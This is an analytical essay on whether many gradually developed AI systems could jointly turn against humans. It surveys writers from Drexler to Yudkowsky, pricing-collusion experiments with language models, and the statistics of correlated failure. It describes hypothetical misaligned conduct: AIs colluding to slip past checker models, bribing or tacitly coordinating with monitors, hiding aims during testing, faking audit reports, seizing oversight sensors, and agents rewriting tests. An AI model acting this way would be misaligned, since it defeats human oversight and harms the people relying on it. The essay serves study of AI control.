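# Would many different AI systems, developed gradually, be unlikely to turn against humans together?

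## The claim, its premises and its history

Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) hold that many different AI systems, developed gradually, would be unlikely to turn against humans together. They picture a world in which AI improves in small steps, many organisations build and sell it, and the systems do different jobs and pursue different goals. They argue that if one system set out to harm people, other systems would stand in its way, and most of these would be about as capable and have no particular reason to help it.

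The claim responds to an old fear that machines will take control from humans. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), the engineer Eric Drexler finds this fear in remarks by four computer scientists. Alan Turing expected around 1951 that thinking machines would eventually take control, and Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky in 1970 as saying that people would then "survive at their sufferance". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have voiced similar worries in the 2020s. Drexler reads these remarks as a story of "us" against "them", in which weak humans confront a single cohesive group of intelligent machines, and he objects that the cohesion is an assumption. His reading fits Turing and Minsky better than Hinton and Bengio, whose quoted remarks concern one superintelligent system. A single system would not need to coordinate with others, so the claim about many systems answers that worry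 only if no single system gets that far ahead.

### Models, instances and agents

"Many AI systems" can mean several things, so some terms need defining. A *model* is a trained AI system. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, determine how it responds to any input. *Training* is the automated process that sets those weights. A program repeatedly gives the model examples or tasks, scores its outputs, and adjusts the weights slightly to make better-scoring outputs more likely. Developers choose the data and the scoring, but they don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so they have to test the model to find out how it behaves.

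*Fine-tuning* is a further and usually much shorter round of training on selected material. Developers use it to turn a general model into, for example, a customer-service assistant or a specialist in tax law. Several companies can fine-tune the same general model differently and sell the results under different names, so two products that behave quite differently may share most of their training.

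An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Thousands can run at once from the same weights, each on its own task and isolated from the others unless someone connects them. An *agent* is an instance that takes actions over many steps, such as running code, checking the result, sending a message and trying something else. An economy could use ten million agents that are all instances of five or six models. How much safety their number provides depends heavily on whether they count as ten million systems or as five or six.

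A system is *misaligned* when it pursues something its developers and users did not want. This can happen without malice, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well, and that behaviour can do damage elsewhere. For instance, a coding agent trained to make tests pass may learn to rewrite the tests. The more serious worry is that a system's aims would give it a reason to resist correction, hide what it was doing or take resources from people.

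### The argument in six premises

None of the claim's main defenders sets out the whole case in one place. Assembled from their writings, it runs like this:

1. Progress is gradual, so no system is far ahead of the rest.
2. There are many capable systems.
3. Their goals differ.
4. They are independent, so they do not all go wrong together.
5. Systems with different goals gain little by cooperating against people.
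6. A large joint plan is hard to keep secret.

Therefore quiet coordination against humans is unlikely.

Imagine a bank that has one company's model write its software and another company's model review every change. The writing model is misaligned and tries to add a hidden way to move money. Because progress has been gradual, the reviewer is nearly as capable as the writer and can spot the trick. It does not share the writer's flaw and has no use for the money. The writer could offer it something else in return for silence, but it would have to send the offer through some channel, and a bank with plenty of capable systems to choose from can have a third one monitor that channel. One bribe would be enough if there were only two systems, but with two hundred the writer would have to win over or get past many of them, and any of them might leave the joint plan or reveal it.

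Some of these premises depend on others. Having many systems (premise 2) helps little without gradual progress (premise 1), because a thousand weak systems can't restrain one that is far more capable. The argument needs many systems close to the most capable one, and there will be many only while none gets far ahead. The number of systems and their differing goals (premises 2 and 3) also support premise 6, on secrecy, because each additional participant in a plot could reveal it, and one with different goals has less reason to keep it secret.

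Premise 3, that the systems would have differing goals, does not by itself establish premise 5, that they would gain little from cooperation. People who want different things trade all the time, and the difference often makes the trade worthwhile. Two AI systems with unrelated goals might both prefer a world in which humans could no longer switch them off. That shared preference may or may not be enough to hold a pact together, so premise 5 needs a separate argument.

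Independence (premise 4) does not follow from the other premises. Many systems with different goals can still share a fault because their developers used similar data or methods. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger expects advanced systems to be much alike in whether they are aligned. Premise 4 also matters for failures that involve no agreement or secrecy, which premises 5 and 6 do not address. For example, a common flaw could make a hundred systems go wrong at once. The conclusion as worded, about quiet coordination, might still hold without premise 4, although more misaligned systems would then be available to conspire. The broader claim that AI systems would not turn on people together for any reason would fail without it.

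### The alternative: one system far ahead

*The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper on how many powerful AI systems there will be, calls a scenario unipolar if a single extremely powerful superintelligence shapes the future, and multipolar if several do, whether by cooperating or by fighting. (A superintelligence is an AI system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.) Defenders of the claim are comparing a gradual, multipolar world with a sudden, unipolar one, where one system pulls ahead before anybody can respond. In the unipolar case, premises 1 and 2 are false, and the other premises hardly matter because the leading system doesn't need help from other AI systems.

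People in this debate call the sudden version "foom". In *AI Risk Again*, the economist Robin Hanson (2023) lists what would have to happen for it to come true. A single small AI venture must happen to find an innovation that takes its system from tiny, compared with the world economy, to more powerful than everything else combined, including all other AIs. The venture must keep rivals from using the innovation in the meantime. The system must be far smarter in almost every important area, and very good at managing its own enormous internal organisation. It must also be an agent with its own plans, not just a tool. Finally, after the system has behaved well in testing, its aims must turn out to be badly wrong, either because they changed too quickly for anyone to notice or because it had been hiding them.

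Hanson grants that all this is logically possible but objects to the high probability that others give it. The list seems a fair account of what the sudden scenario involves. Hanson also remarked that the chatbots of early 2023 were nothing like the system in the story, but this is out of date, since agents are now an ordinary commercial product.

Even if AI develops gradually, a world of many systems may not last. *The Polarity Problem* starts from the natural thought that a power-seeking system with enough control over the future would use that control to stop others from gaining similar power. Premise 1 therefore has to stay true beyond the first few years of close competition, for as long as some system could turn a lead into permanent control.

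### From Minsky to *Gaming the Future*

Drexler traces the idea back to about 1990. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls a conversation in which Minsky, who had talked of survival at the computers' sufferance, urged him to publish it. The idea was that people could get trustworthy answers to questions about AI safety from untrustworthy AI systems if engineers made the systems diverse, had them check one another and kept them from cooperating. Drexler regrets any confusion the delay in publication may have caused. The account rests on his memory some thirty-five years later, and Minsky, who died in 2016, can't confirm it.

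Nearly three decades later, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, proposed that advanced AI could arrive as a wide range of services, each built for some task, without any all-purpose agent that had aims of its own. Section 20 considers using superintelligent question-answering systems to help solve safety problems, with other such systems checking the answers. Sceptics objected that the systems would collude. Drexler replied that engineers can prevent this by making the systems differ in capabilities, knowledge, situation and role, and he listed conditions that help or hinder collusion. He added that good engineering tends to produce the conditions that hinder collusion anyway, because anyone who wants reliable answers will want several competing proposals and a variety of critics.

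In another footnote, Drexler considers a harder case, in which superintelligent systems in near isolation infer that others like them exist and collude with them on that basis. Drexler answers that systems this perceptive would also infer that some of the others were adversarial judges and competitors, and would conclude that joint deception was risky or hopeless. This is a good answer if the judges would refuse to join. But if the judges also stood to gain from the joint plan, the systems could infer that too, and the footnote gives no separate argument that the judges wouldn't gain. Drexler could fairly respond that the burden of proof lies with those who argue that collusion is likely. Drexler's report quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who complained in 2015 that the case for robust collusion rested on implicit assumptions and that nobody had made it explicit.

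In 2022 Drexler posted a revised version online, with slightly more cautious wording. In the 2019 text he had stated without qualification that the potential for successful collusion decreases as the number of actors rises. In the revision, which *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* largely reprints, he wrote that a larger number "can make" collusion more difficult, and he added restricted communication to the list of conditions. He also made clear in 2022 that he was claiming only that some ways of combining AI systems resist collusion, so a critic does not refute the claim by describing a combination that fails to resist it.

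This is much weaker than the six-premise argument. Drexler is describing systems that someone has deliberately assembled, with control over what information each one receives. To conclude that the many systems operating in an open economy would be unlikely to collude, we must also assume that companies will build this way without being required to. Drexler gives reasons to expect that they might, based on what engineers would find natural, but a company in a hurry may find it more natural to buy one very good model and use it for everything.

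Hanson reached a similar view through economics, largely while arguing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote for the same blog and later became the best-known advocate of the opposite position. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said his part in the discussion began with their exchanges more than a decade earlier.

Hanson's fullest short statement of the argument is *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson, 2022). It assumes that AI will spread much as energy and transport technologies did, with many competing suppliers, similar prices, and abilities that rise no faster than customers can put them to use. Hanson observes that people mostly harm each other through relationships such as landlord and tenant or army and army, and that competition limits the harm, since a tenant, for example, can go to another landlord. AI systems that took over such roles would compete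 with other AI systems, and people would have AI advisers of their own. If the AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stopped sending them to waiting passengers, the firm would quickly notice and replace it. An AI that ran the entire firm, or an army, and stopped answering to its owners could do substantial damage before they cut off its resources. Hanson compares this to a coup, a danger that firms and governments already know how to live with, and thinks liability insurance is enough for cases where an owner loses control of an AI that drives a car or flies a plane. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson calls the most likely outcome "lawful capitalism", in which the best AIs in each area have many rivals of similar ability.

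In *AI Risk Again*, Hanson roughly estimates what people could lose through imperfect control of AI. The leaders of organisations already take more for themselves than owners and customers would like, an excess that economists call a rent. Hanson thinks that if AI-run ventures took two or four times as much, people could still have a rich and growing future. Some ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup from time to time, but he thinks people as a whole would do fine because each venture would be only a small part of the world.

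Hanson's ventures would do fine as long as the coups came one at a time, but many could come at once if the AIs that run the ventures share a fault or agree to act together. Similarly, an insurer can pay for occasional house fires but goes bankrupt if the whole city burns on one night. Neither blog post discusses shared faults. On agreements between AIs, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* only remarks in passing that Yudkowsky's expectation of AIs merging into one system is quite implausible. Hanson's argument therefore assumes premise 4 (independence) and premise 5 (little gain from cooperation), and the posts give little support for either.

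The Foresight Institute, a non-profit organisation that Drexler co-founded, developed the same idea into a programme for institutions in its book *Gaming the Future*. The chapter on AI, *Welcome New Players*, argues against creating an "AGI singleton". AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, and a singleton is one that dominates the world. One objection is that nobody knows how to give such a system the right values. The other is that a nuclear power would have a reason to strike first if it believed, even falsely, that a rival was about to acquire a world-conquering AI.

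Foresight would rather fit AI systems into the kind of arrangement that already restrains powerful organisations, and takes the United States Constitution as a model. The Constitution gives each official only as much power as the job requires and sets institutions against each other, even though this slows them down. Many AIs with conflicting goals and limited power could check each other in the same way, so nobody would have to build a single AI with exactly the right goals. The idea is an old one in Foresight's circle. The chapter quotes Drexler's suggestion "that AI systems can control AI systems" and dates it to 1988, although *Engines of Creation*, the book it cites, came out in 1986. Either date is earlier than the conversation with Minsky. According to the chapter, Sam Altman of OpenAI also expected that many AIs would work to stop the occasional bad actor.

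The analogy with the Constitution is weakest on the role of people. The branches of the American government restrain one another in a country whose citizens vote, own property and sit on juries. AI systems could restrain one another just as thoroughly while leaving humans no part in the arrangement. Foresight recognizes some of this danger. The chapter argues for relying on many AIs, but it warns that AI agents could out-cooperate humans. They might read each other's source code and so make binding commitments that people cannot match, and they can already hide messages in innocent-looking text. The chapter also makes its argument conditional on each AI's size, because an AI has an interest in keeping to the rules while it is a small player among many, but may lose that interest once the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is.

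### The opposing tradition

Other writers hold that sufficiently advanced AI systems would find ways to cooperate whatever people did to divide them. The standard statement is points 34 and 35 of Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). In point 34, he argues that humans cannot take part in the agreements superintelligences would make with each other, for instance because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. Twenty superintelligences with different goals would therefore naturally cooperate among themselves and leave humanity out. Point 35 is about schemes for playing AIs off against each other. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants staples, and a second AI that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit itself to share the universe with any checker that let the designs through, and a checker able to verify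 the commitment would have good reason to accept. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* later defends the same conclusion. It begins by supposing that no laboratory has a significant lead and that many AIs have similar ability, and so grants premises 1 and 2. The dispute is then mostly over premise 5. It is also partly over timing, because Yudkowsky's bargain requires each AI to verify the other's commitment, and he explicitly excludes human-level intelligences from it. Hanson's taxi scheduler is far below that level. The claim could therefore be true of the first systems and false of their successors.

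## Three kinds of coordinated failure

Yudkowsky's bargain over staples and paperclips involves an offer, a commitment and a plan that both AIs hide from people. But many AI systems could harm people at the same time without any of these. *Coordinated failure* means many AI systems acting against human interests at the same time, for whatever reason. There are three kinds, and a defence against one may not work against the others.

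*Collusion* is coordinated failure by agreement, in which the systems exchange messages and hide a joint plan from people. They need a way to communicate, and each system that learns of the plan has to prefer joining it, or at least keeping quiet, to exposing it. Diversity therefore prevents collusion only if the systems' interests differ, so that some of those invited to join would lose from the plan or gain by reporting it. Differences in design aren't enough on their own, since two models from rival companies can make a deal if both benefit from it.

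*Tacit coordination* occurs when systems match their behaviour without exchanging messages, because each predicts what the others will do. Two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock without having arranged it. Each system must be able to predict the others fairly well and have a reason to match them. Systems that reason differently or see different information are harder for each other to predict. Opposed interests also make tacit coordination less likely, because they remove the reason to match.

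*Common-cause failure* happens when systems that aren't cooperating fail together because they share a fault. It can happen even if none of the systems has information about the others. To prevent it, the systems must differ in the part where the fault lies. If the fault came from an error in the training data, they need different data. Giving two instances of one model different owners, jobs or goals does not remove a fault in the weights they share.

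In principle, an experimenter could tell the three kinds of failure apart by first blocking messages between the systems. If the systems stop acting together, they were colluding. If they continue, the experimenter can change what one system sees or believes about the others. A system that was coordinating tacitly should then behave differently, while one with a shared fault should keep failing in the same way. The kinds can also combine, as when a fault in one model's training makes thousands of its instances willing to collude.

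Most of the case for the claim concerns collusion. Premises 5 and 6 are about whether the systems would benefit from a bargain and whether it would leak. Drexler's footnote on near-isolated systems that infer each other's existence is a rare discussion of tacit coordination. But in the example of the bank with two hundred AI systems, the bank would lose as much money if all the reviewers had the same blind spot as it would if they colluded. The writing model wouldn't have to win over any of them, and there would be no secret to leak.

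A reviewer with a blind spot hasn't turned against anyone, but the shared fault could also be a bad aim that many systems acquired in the same way and act on at the same time. The claim that AI systems are unlikely to turn against humans together has to cover both that case and tacit coordination.

### Identical instances with the same wrong answer

Suppose a thousand hospitals each ask an instance of the same model whether two drugs are safe together, and every instance wrongly answers yes. This is a common-cause failure, because each instance would have made the same mistake if it had been running alone. It looks like a conspiracy to anyone who only counts the wrong answers.

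Suppose instead that one instance knows the right answer but gives a wrong one because it expects the instance checking its work to let it through. The hospital sees the same output, but this is tacit coordination. Identical instances are well placed to coordinate this way because each can predict the other by working out what it would do itself. The hospital could test for this by telling the first instance that a different model will check its work. If it then gives the right answer, it had given the wrong one because of what it expected from the checker. A hospital that uses one model for both jobs therefore runs two risks, a shared blind spot and a checker that the first instance can easily predict.

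### Sellers that keep prices high without communicating

The best evidence on tacit coordination comes from economists who let computer programs set prices. They usually call the result "algorithmic collusion", which is confusing here because the programs exchange no messages. The term is also very broad. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a definition that covers any case where learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without a human designing them to. That definition could apply equally well whether the high prices came from a fault the programs share or from the programs predicting each other.

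In the usual experiment, several sellers set their prices simultaneously, see the results, and repeat this for hundreds of periods. Cheaper sellers attract more customers, but not all of them. At the *competitive price*, no seller could earn more in that period by changing only its own price. The *monopoly price* is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge. When prices are between the two, any seller can immediately earn more by undercutting the others, so high prices last only if something discourages undercutting.

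Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which prices bring the most profit over time. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. A price cut led to a period of low prices, as punishment, and then a gradual return to high ones. Punishment suggests tacit coordination, because each program's price depends on what the other has just done. But Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, cites later work that disputes this reading, arguing that prices can look collusive merely because the programs explored too little to find anything better. Two copies of a program with that flaw would both get stuck at high prices, which would be a common-cause failure.

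Fish and colleagues replaced the learning programs with GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They told each of two sellers to maximise long-run profit. Each seller received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its own earlier notes. The instructions did not suggest cooperating or disclose that the rival was a program. They ran the market 42 times for 300 periods each, using one wording of the instructions in half the runs and a second wording in the rest. Both wordings led to prices above the competitive level. Profits came close to a monopolist's when the wording only repeated the profit goal, but the effect was weaker when it also mentioned that lower prices sell more.

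They then rewound the runs to an early period and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. After that, the seller charged substantially more. This is close to the test of changing what a system believes about the others, and it points to tacit coordination. The effect also appears in a model newer than GPT-4. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) found the same effect of wording with DeepSeek-V3.1, though the outcomes were further from monopoly.

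In all these runs the sellers used the same model, which should have made it easy for them to predict each other. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between sellers would weaken collusion. Two patient sellers, both using the open model DeepSeek-R1, kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one of them cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. When a DeepSeek-R1 seller faced a Q-learning program, the figure was 2% or 8%, depending on whether the program had stopped learning. A difference in model size barely mattered (21%), because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. With three sellers, prices rose to 36% above the competitive level, but they fell to 11% with four and 3% with five.

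The sellers' prices also depend on what they can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of the sellers' set-up at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and replacing the raw price record with a summary lowered prices more than any other single change. When sellers had the raw record and the rival's prices, 96% to 99% of their written notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% when they had neither.

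None of this tells us whether buying from different AI companies would help. Lee's experiment, from September 2026, addresses that directly. Lee gave four sellers the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, in eleven combinations, and ran each combination 20 times for 200 periods. The main measure is an index of profit:

index = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

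It is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level.

| Sellers | Mean index | Runs near monopoly profit (of 20) | Runs with settled prices (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 17 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 16 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 5 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 4 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 19 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 14 | 14 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 6 | 1 |
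| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 5 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 6 | 3 |
| Two DeepSeek, two GPT | −0.11 | 4 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 3 | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably lower profits. The mixed markets averaged 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, a gap that could easily be chance. The most profitable market mixed Gemini and Claude. (The figure for four GPT sellers is low because their prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left, not because the sellers competed.) Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in *Institutional AI* (2026), tested pairs of models from three companies in a market where sellers choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee's summary, mixed pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

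The market with one of each model had an index close to zero, the result most favorable to the claim. But it is the only combination of more than two models that Lee tried, and it includes GPT, which kept prices moving in every market it joined. The result may therefore be due to one erratic seller rather than to diversity itself. Garra's experiment gives some support to this explanation, since adding a seller that acted at random lowered prices more than either a warning or a system of expected fines.

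Lee's data also show that tacit coordination can be hard to distinguish from common-cause failure. Every Gemini seller in every run opened at 3.00. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed there, far above the monopoly price, and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. This looks more like four instances giving the same bad answer than coordination for gain. Even in the profitable markets, Gemini and Claude sellers largely stopped reacting to each other after about thirty periods, and responded to a new undercut by lowering their own price only about one time in five. Some apparent tacit coordination may be a shared tendency to leave prices alone.

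The experiments suggest that whether diversity makes AI systems less likely to coordinate depends on how the systems differ. Having different suppliers did little by itself to prevent coordination, while differences in patience, information and decision method did more. The experiments are weaker evidence about anything as drastic as turning on humans. The sellers had hundreds of rounds to learn each other's habits, and a mistake cost them only a little profit, while systems that tried to seize power might get only one attempt. The sellers were also doing what their owners had asked, and the harm fell on customers.

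### Many systems failing in the same crisis

*What failure looks like* (Christiano 2019) describes a catastrophe in a world that has gone much as Hanson expects, with AI spread widely through the economy and no single system in charge. The problem starts in training, when developers search through a huge number of possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. A system that mainly wanted influence would also score well, because performing well gets people to rely on it. Testing for good character may not help, since seeming nice would then be the best way to gain influence. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems.

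In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems do useful work and look harmless while people can still switch them off. Meanwhile, society comes to depend so heavily on automation that it could not recover if much of it failed at once. Then a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes a few automated systems to go wrong. Their failure creates conditions even less like those other systems were trained on, so those systems begin to fail too, and frightened people make things worse. Christiano calls this a "correlated automation failure". The influence-seeking systems survive it, and they are too sophisticated for people to remove.

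The account does not depend on any agreement between the systems. In the comments on the essay, a reader suggested that AIs might merge and so gain an advantage over people. Christiano replied that this would add to the risk but not change the broad outline.

The crisis, though, involves two different kinds of coordinated failure. The brittle systems stop working properly in unfamiliar conditions, which is closest to common-cause failure because they all share that weakness. But a failure can also cascade between systems with different weaknesses. If the software that runs a power grid fails, a hospital's scheduling system may face a situation unlike anything in its training, even if the two share no code or data. Diversity of design helps here only if some systems keep working while others are down.

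The influence-seeking systems, by contrast, misbehave because their incentives have changed. Once people can no longer recover, a system has more to gain from grabbing influence than from continuing to behave. Each system could work this out alone from the news. But whether people can recover depends partly on how many other systems stop obeying, so a careful influence-seeker would have to predict what the rest will do. Depositors in a bank run similarly rush to withdraw their money because they expect others to. This would be tacit coordination, with the crisis as the signal to start. Christiano does not spell out that step. An influence-seeker that guessed wrong would expose itself for nothing, which is some reason to expect hesitation.

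This scenario is hypothetical, and Christiano grants that any precise picture of catastrophe is unlikely to come true in detail. But it shows that the claim can be false even if premises 5 and 6 are both true.

### Which takeover scenarios involve an agreement

Christiano's account is typical in this respect. Only one of seven well-known scenarios in which AI systems take control from people depends on an agreement between the AIs.

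Two of the seven stories have a single winner. In one, a single system takes over suddenly, either because its developers gave it the wrong objective or because it picked up an unintended one during training. In the other, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, many systems share the economy until one gains enough computing hardware and improves itself enough to defeat the rest.

The remaining five involve many systems. *What failure looks like* describes two of them. One is the cascade. In the other, which comes earlier in the paper, systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as a fall in *reported* crime, and people slowly lose their influence without any revolt. In a later story by Christiano, the systems eventually seize the sensors and records that people use to judge the systems' work. Some systems collude along the way, as when an automated factory and its auditors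 produce a false quarterly report together, but people notice and patch such incidents, and the final takeover does not depend on them. In AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web", automated companies trade with one another to maximise output until they have used up resources that humans need to live. These companies cooperate openly, through ordinary commerce.

The exception is another of Critch's scenarios, the "flash economy", in which several systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide the Earth and the space above it into sectors to avoid fighting each other. It is also the only one of the five scenarios with a sudden jump in ability. The claim is about the gradual scenarios, which happen without a pact, though cooperation could make them worse. In the cascade scenario, systems that have similar goals or are good at working together could pool their abilities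 and take control while each was still too weak to do it alone.

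## Independence and the arithmetic of many systems

Whether AI systems could pool their abilities unnoticed depends partly on how many of them would have to stay quiet. The bank with two hundred systems seems safer than the bank with two because any one of the two hundred might expose a plot. Suppose each of N systems would reveal a joint plan with probability q, independently of the others. Each stays silent with probability 1 − q, so all of them stay silent with probability (1 − q)^N, and

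chance that at least one reveals the plan = 1 − (1 − q)^N

If q = 0.1, each system has a 10% chance of revealing the plan. The probability that twenty such systems all stay silent is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so the plan is revealed about 88% of the time. With two hundred systems, the chance that all of them stay silent is less than one in a billion.

The multiplication is valid only if the systems are independent, so that learning that one stayed silent does not change the probability that the next one will. Suppose instead that the twenty are instances of one model and share one disposition, with a 10% chance that it is to reveal plots. Then either all twenty talk or none do, and the plan is exposed 10% of the time, as it would be with one system. The expected number of informants is two, the same as if the systems were independent, but there is a 90% chance that there are none.

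### Between independent and identical

Real systems would probably fall somewhere between these extremes. One way to describe the middle is the beta-binomial model, which Nicola and Goyal (1990) proposed for programs that tend to fail together in *Modeling of correlated failures and community error recovery in multiversion software*. The model treats q as uncertain, with a beta distribution that has parameters a and b. Something common to all the systems, such as their training or the kind of offer they receive, fixes the value of q, and each system then decides separately with that probability. The mean of q is a / (a + b), and the correlation between any two systems is 1 / (a + b + 1). A mean of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.5 require a = 0.1 and b = 0.9.

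The chance of complete silence can then be worked out one system at a time. The first system stays silent with probability 0.9. Its silence is some evidence that q is low, so the chance that the second one talks drops to 0.1/2, or 5%. If the second is silent too, the chance for the third is 0.1/3, and by the twentieth it is 0.1/20, or half a percent. Multiplying the chances of silence gives

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.967 × … × 0.995 ≈ 0.69

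so the plan comes out about 31% of the time. To check the correlation, note that once one system has talked, the model puts the chance that a second one talks at 1.1/2 = 0.55. Both of a given pair therefore talk with probability 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. Independence would make it 0.01. The excess, 0.045, is half of q(1 − q) = 0.09, which is what a correlation of 0.5 means.

| Number of systems | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | All alike |
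|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 31% | 10% |
| 200 | over 99.99% | 45% | 10% |

More systems still help in the middle column, but very slowly. Getting back to 88% would take more than 700 million of them.

The 31% is an illustration, not a forecast. It depends on the beta distribution as well as on the correlation. Suppose that half the time all twenty systems copy a single decision, and the other half they decide independently. Each system still reveals the plan with probability 0.1, and the correlation between any two is still 0.5, but the plan is revealed 49% of the time (halfway between 10% and 88%). So even an exact measurement of the correlation would not be enough to tell us how much protection having many systems provides.

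A common shorthand is the effective number of independent systems:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the average correlation between pairs. Thirty systems with ρ = 0.6 count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.6) = 30 / 18.4, or about 1.6. However many more join, the figure can't rise above 1/ρ, which is about 1.7. A correlation of 0.6 is not far-fetched, since *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of up to about that size between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges counted as 2.2, and all nine were wrong together on 51 items where independence predicted fewer than one.

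The formula for the effective number comes from the statistics of averages. The average of N correlated measurements is as uncertain as the average of this smaller number of independent ones. The formula does not give the chance that at least one system talks. For the twenty systems with correlation 0.5, the effective number is 1.9, and substituting 1.9 for N in the first formula gives 18%, well below the beta-binomial's 31%. The effective number is a good reminder not to count correlated systems as if they were independent, but it is a poor way to calculate the odds of a leak.

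The assumption of independence matters even more for common-cause failures, where there is no plot to reveal. If each of twenty systems has a 10% chance of picking up a dangerous aim in training, the chance that all twenty do is one in 10^20 assuming independence, but about 0.7% in the beta-binomial model with correlation 0.5.

### Separate teams and the same mistakes

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when they wanted programs reliable enough to control aircraft. Spare hardware guards against parts wearing out, because they rarely wear out at the same moment, but a spare copy of a program has the same bugs as the original. Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen, at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run on every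 input, and the system uses the majority result. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, at least two fail on the same input only about three times in a million.

Engineers were already using the idea when Knight and Leveson tested it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. Swedish railway signals in the Gothenburg area turned red whenever two programs disagreed.

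John Knight at the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson at the University of California, Irvine, had 27 students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random test cases, which were different for each program so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results differed from those of a reference program.

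The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 inputs. The observed count was about a hundred standard deviations higher (a test statistic of 100.51), and a statistic above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

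A common teacher or campus can't explain the shared faults, because all those identified in a preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures were independent, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This works in exact arithmetic but fails in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a line by checking only for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs.

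Voting would still have helped a great deal. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, and a majority vote among three would have failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about one, so anyone who certified the system by assuming independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of nearly forty.

The experiment also offers some support for the claim about AI. On every input, at least nineteen of the 27 programs were right, so the group would never have failed if one correct answer had been enough. One informant may be enough to expose a plot among AI systems, provided people can check what it tells them, for example by looking at the line of code that steals the money. If people can't judge the evidence and have to go by what most of the systems tell them, a lone honest system will be outvoted.

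### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked the study for years. They argued that it tested a casual classroom process instead of proper N-version programming, that the problem was too small to allow diversity, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also reported that a later experiment at UCLA, with a stricter process, had found very few identical faults.

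Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 with *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their main point was that the UCLA experiment had never tested for independence. It counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong either way. They also defended the quality of their programs, which failed on 0.07% of inputs, against 27% in an earlier UCLA study (though its test cases may have been unusually hard). The 200 test cases only checked whether a program could enter the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. As for size, their programs averaged 554 lines and the UCLA program had 1,288, so both were tiny by industrial standards. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA team that included Kelly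 himself had collected the same kind of data from 20 new programs and had also rejected independence.

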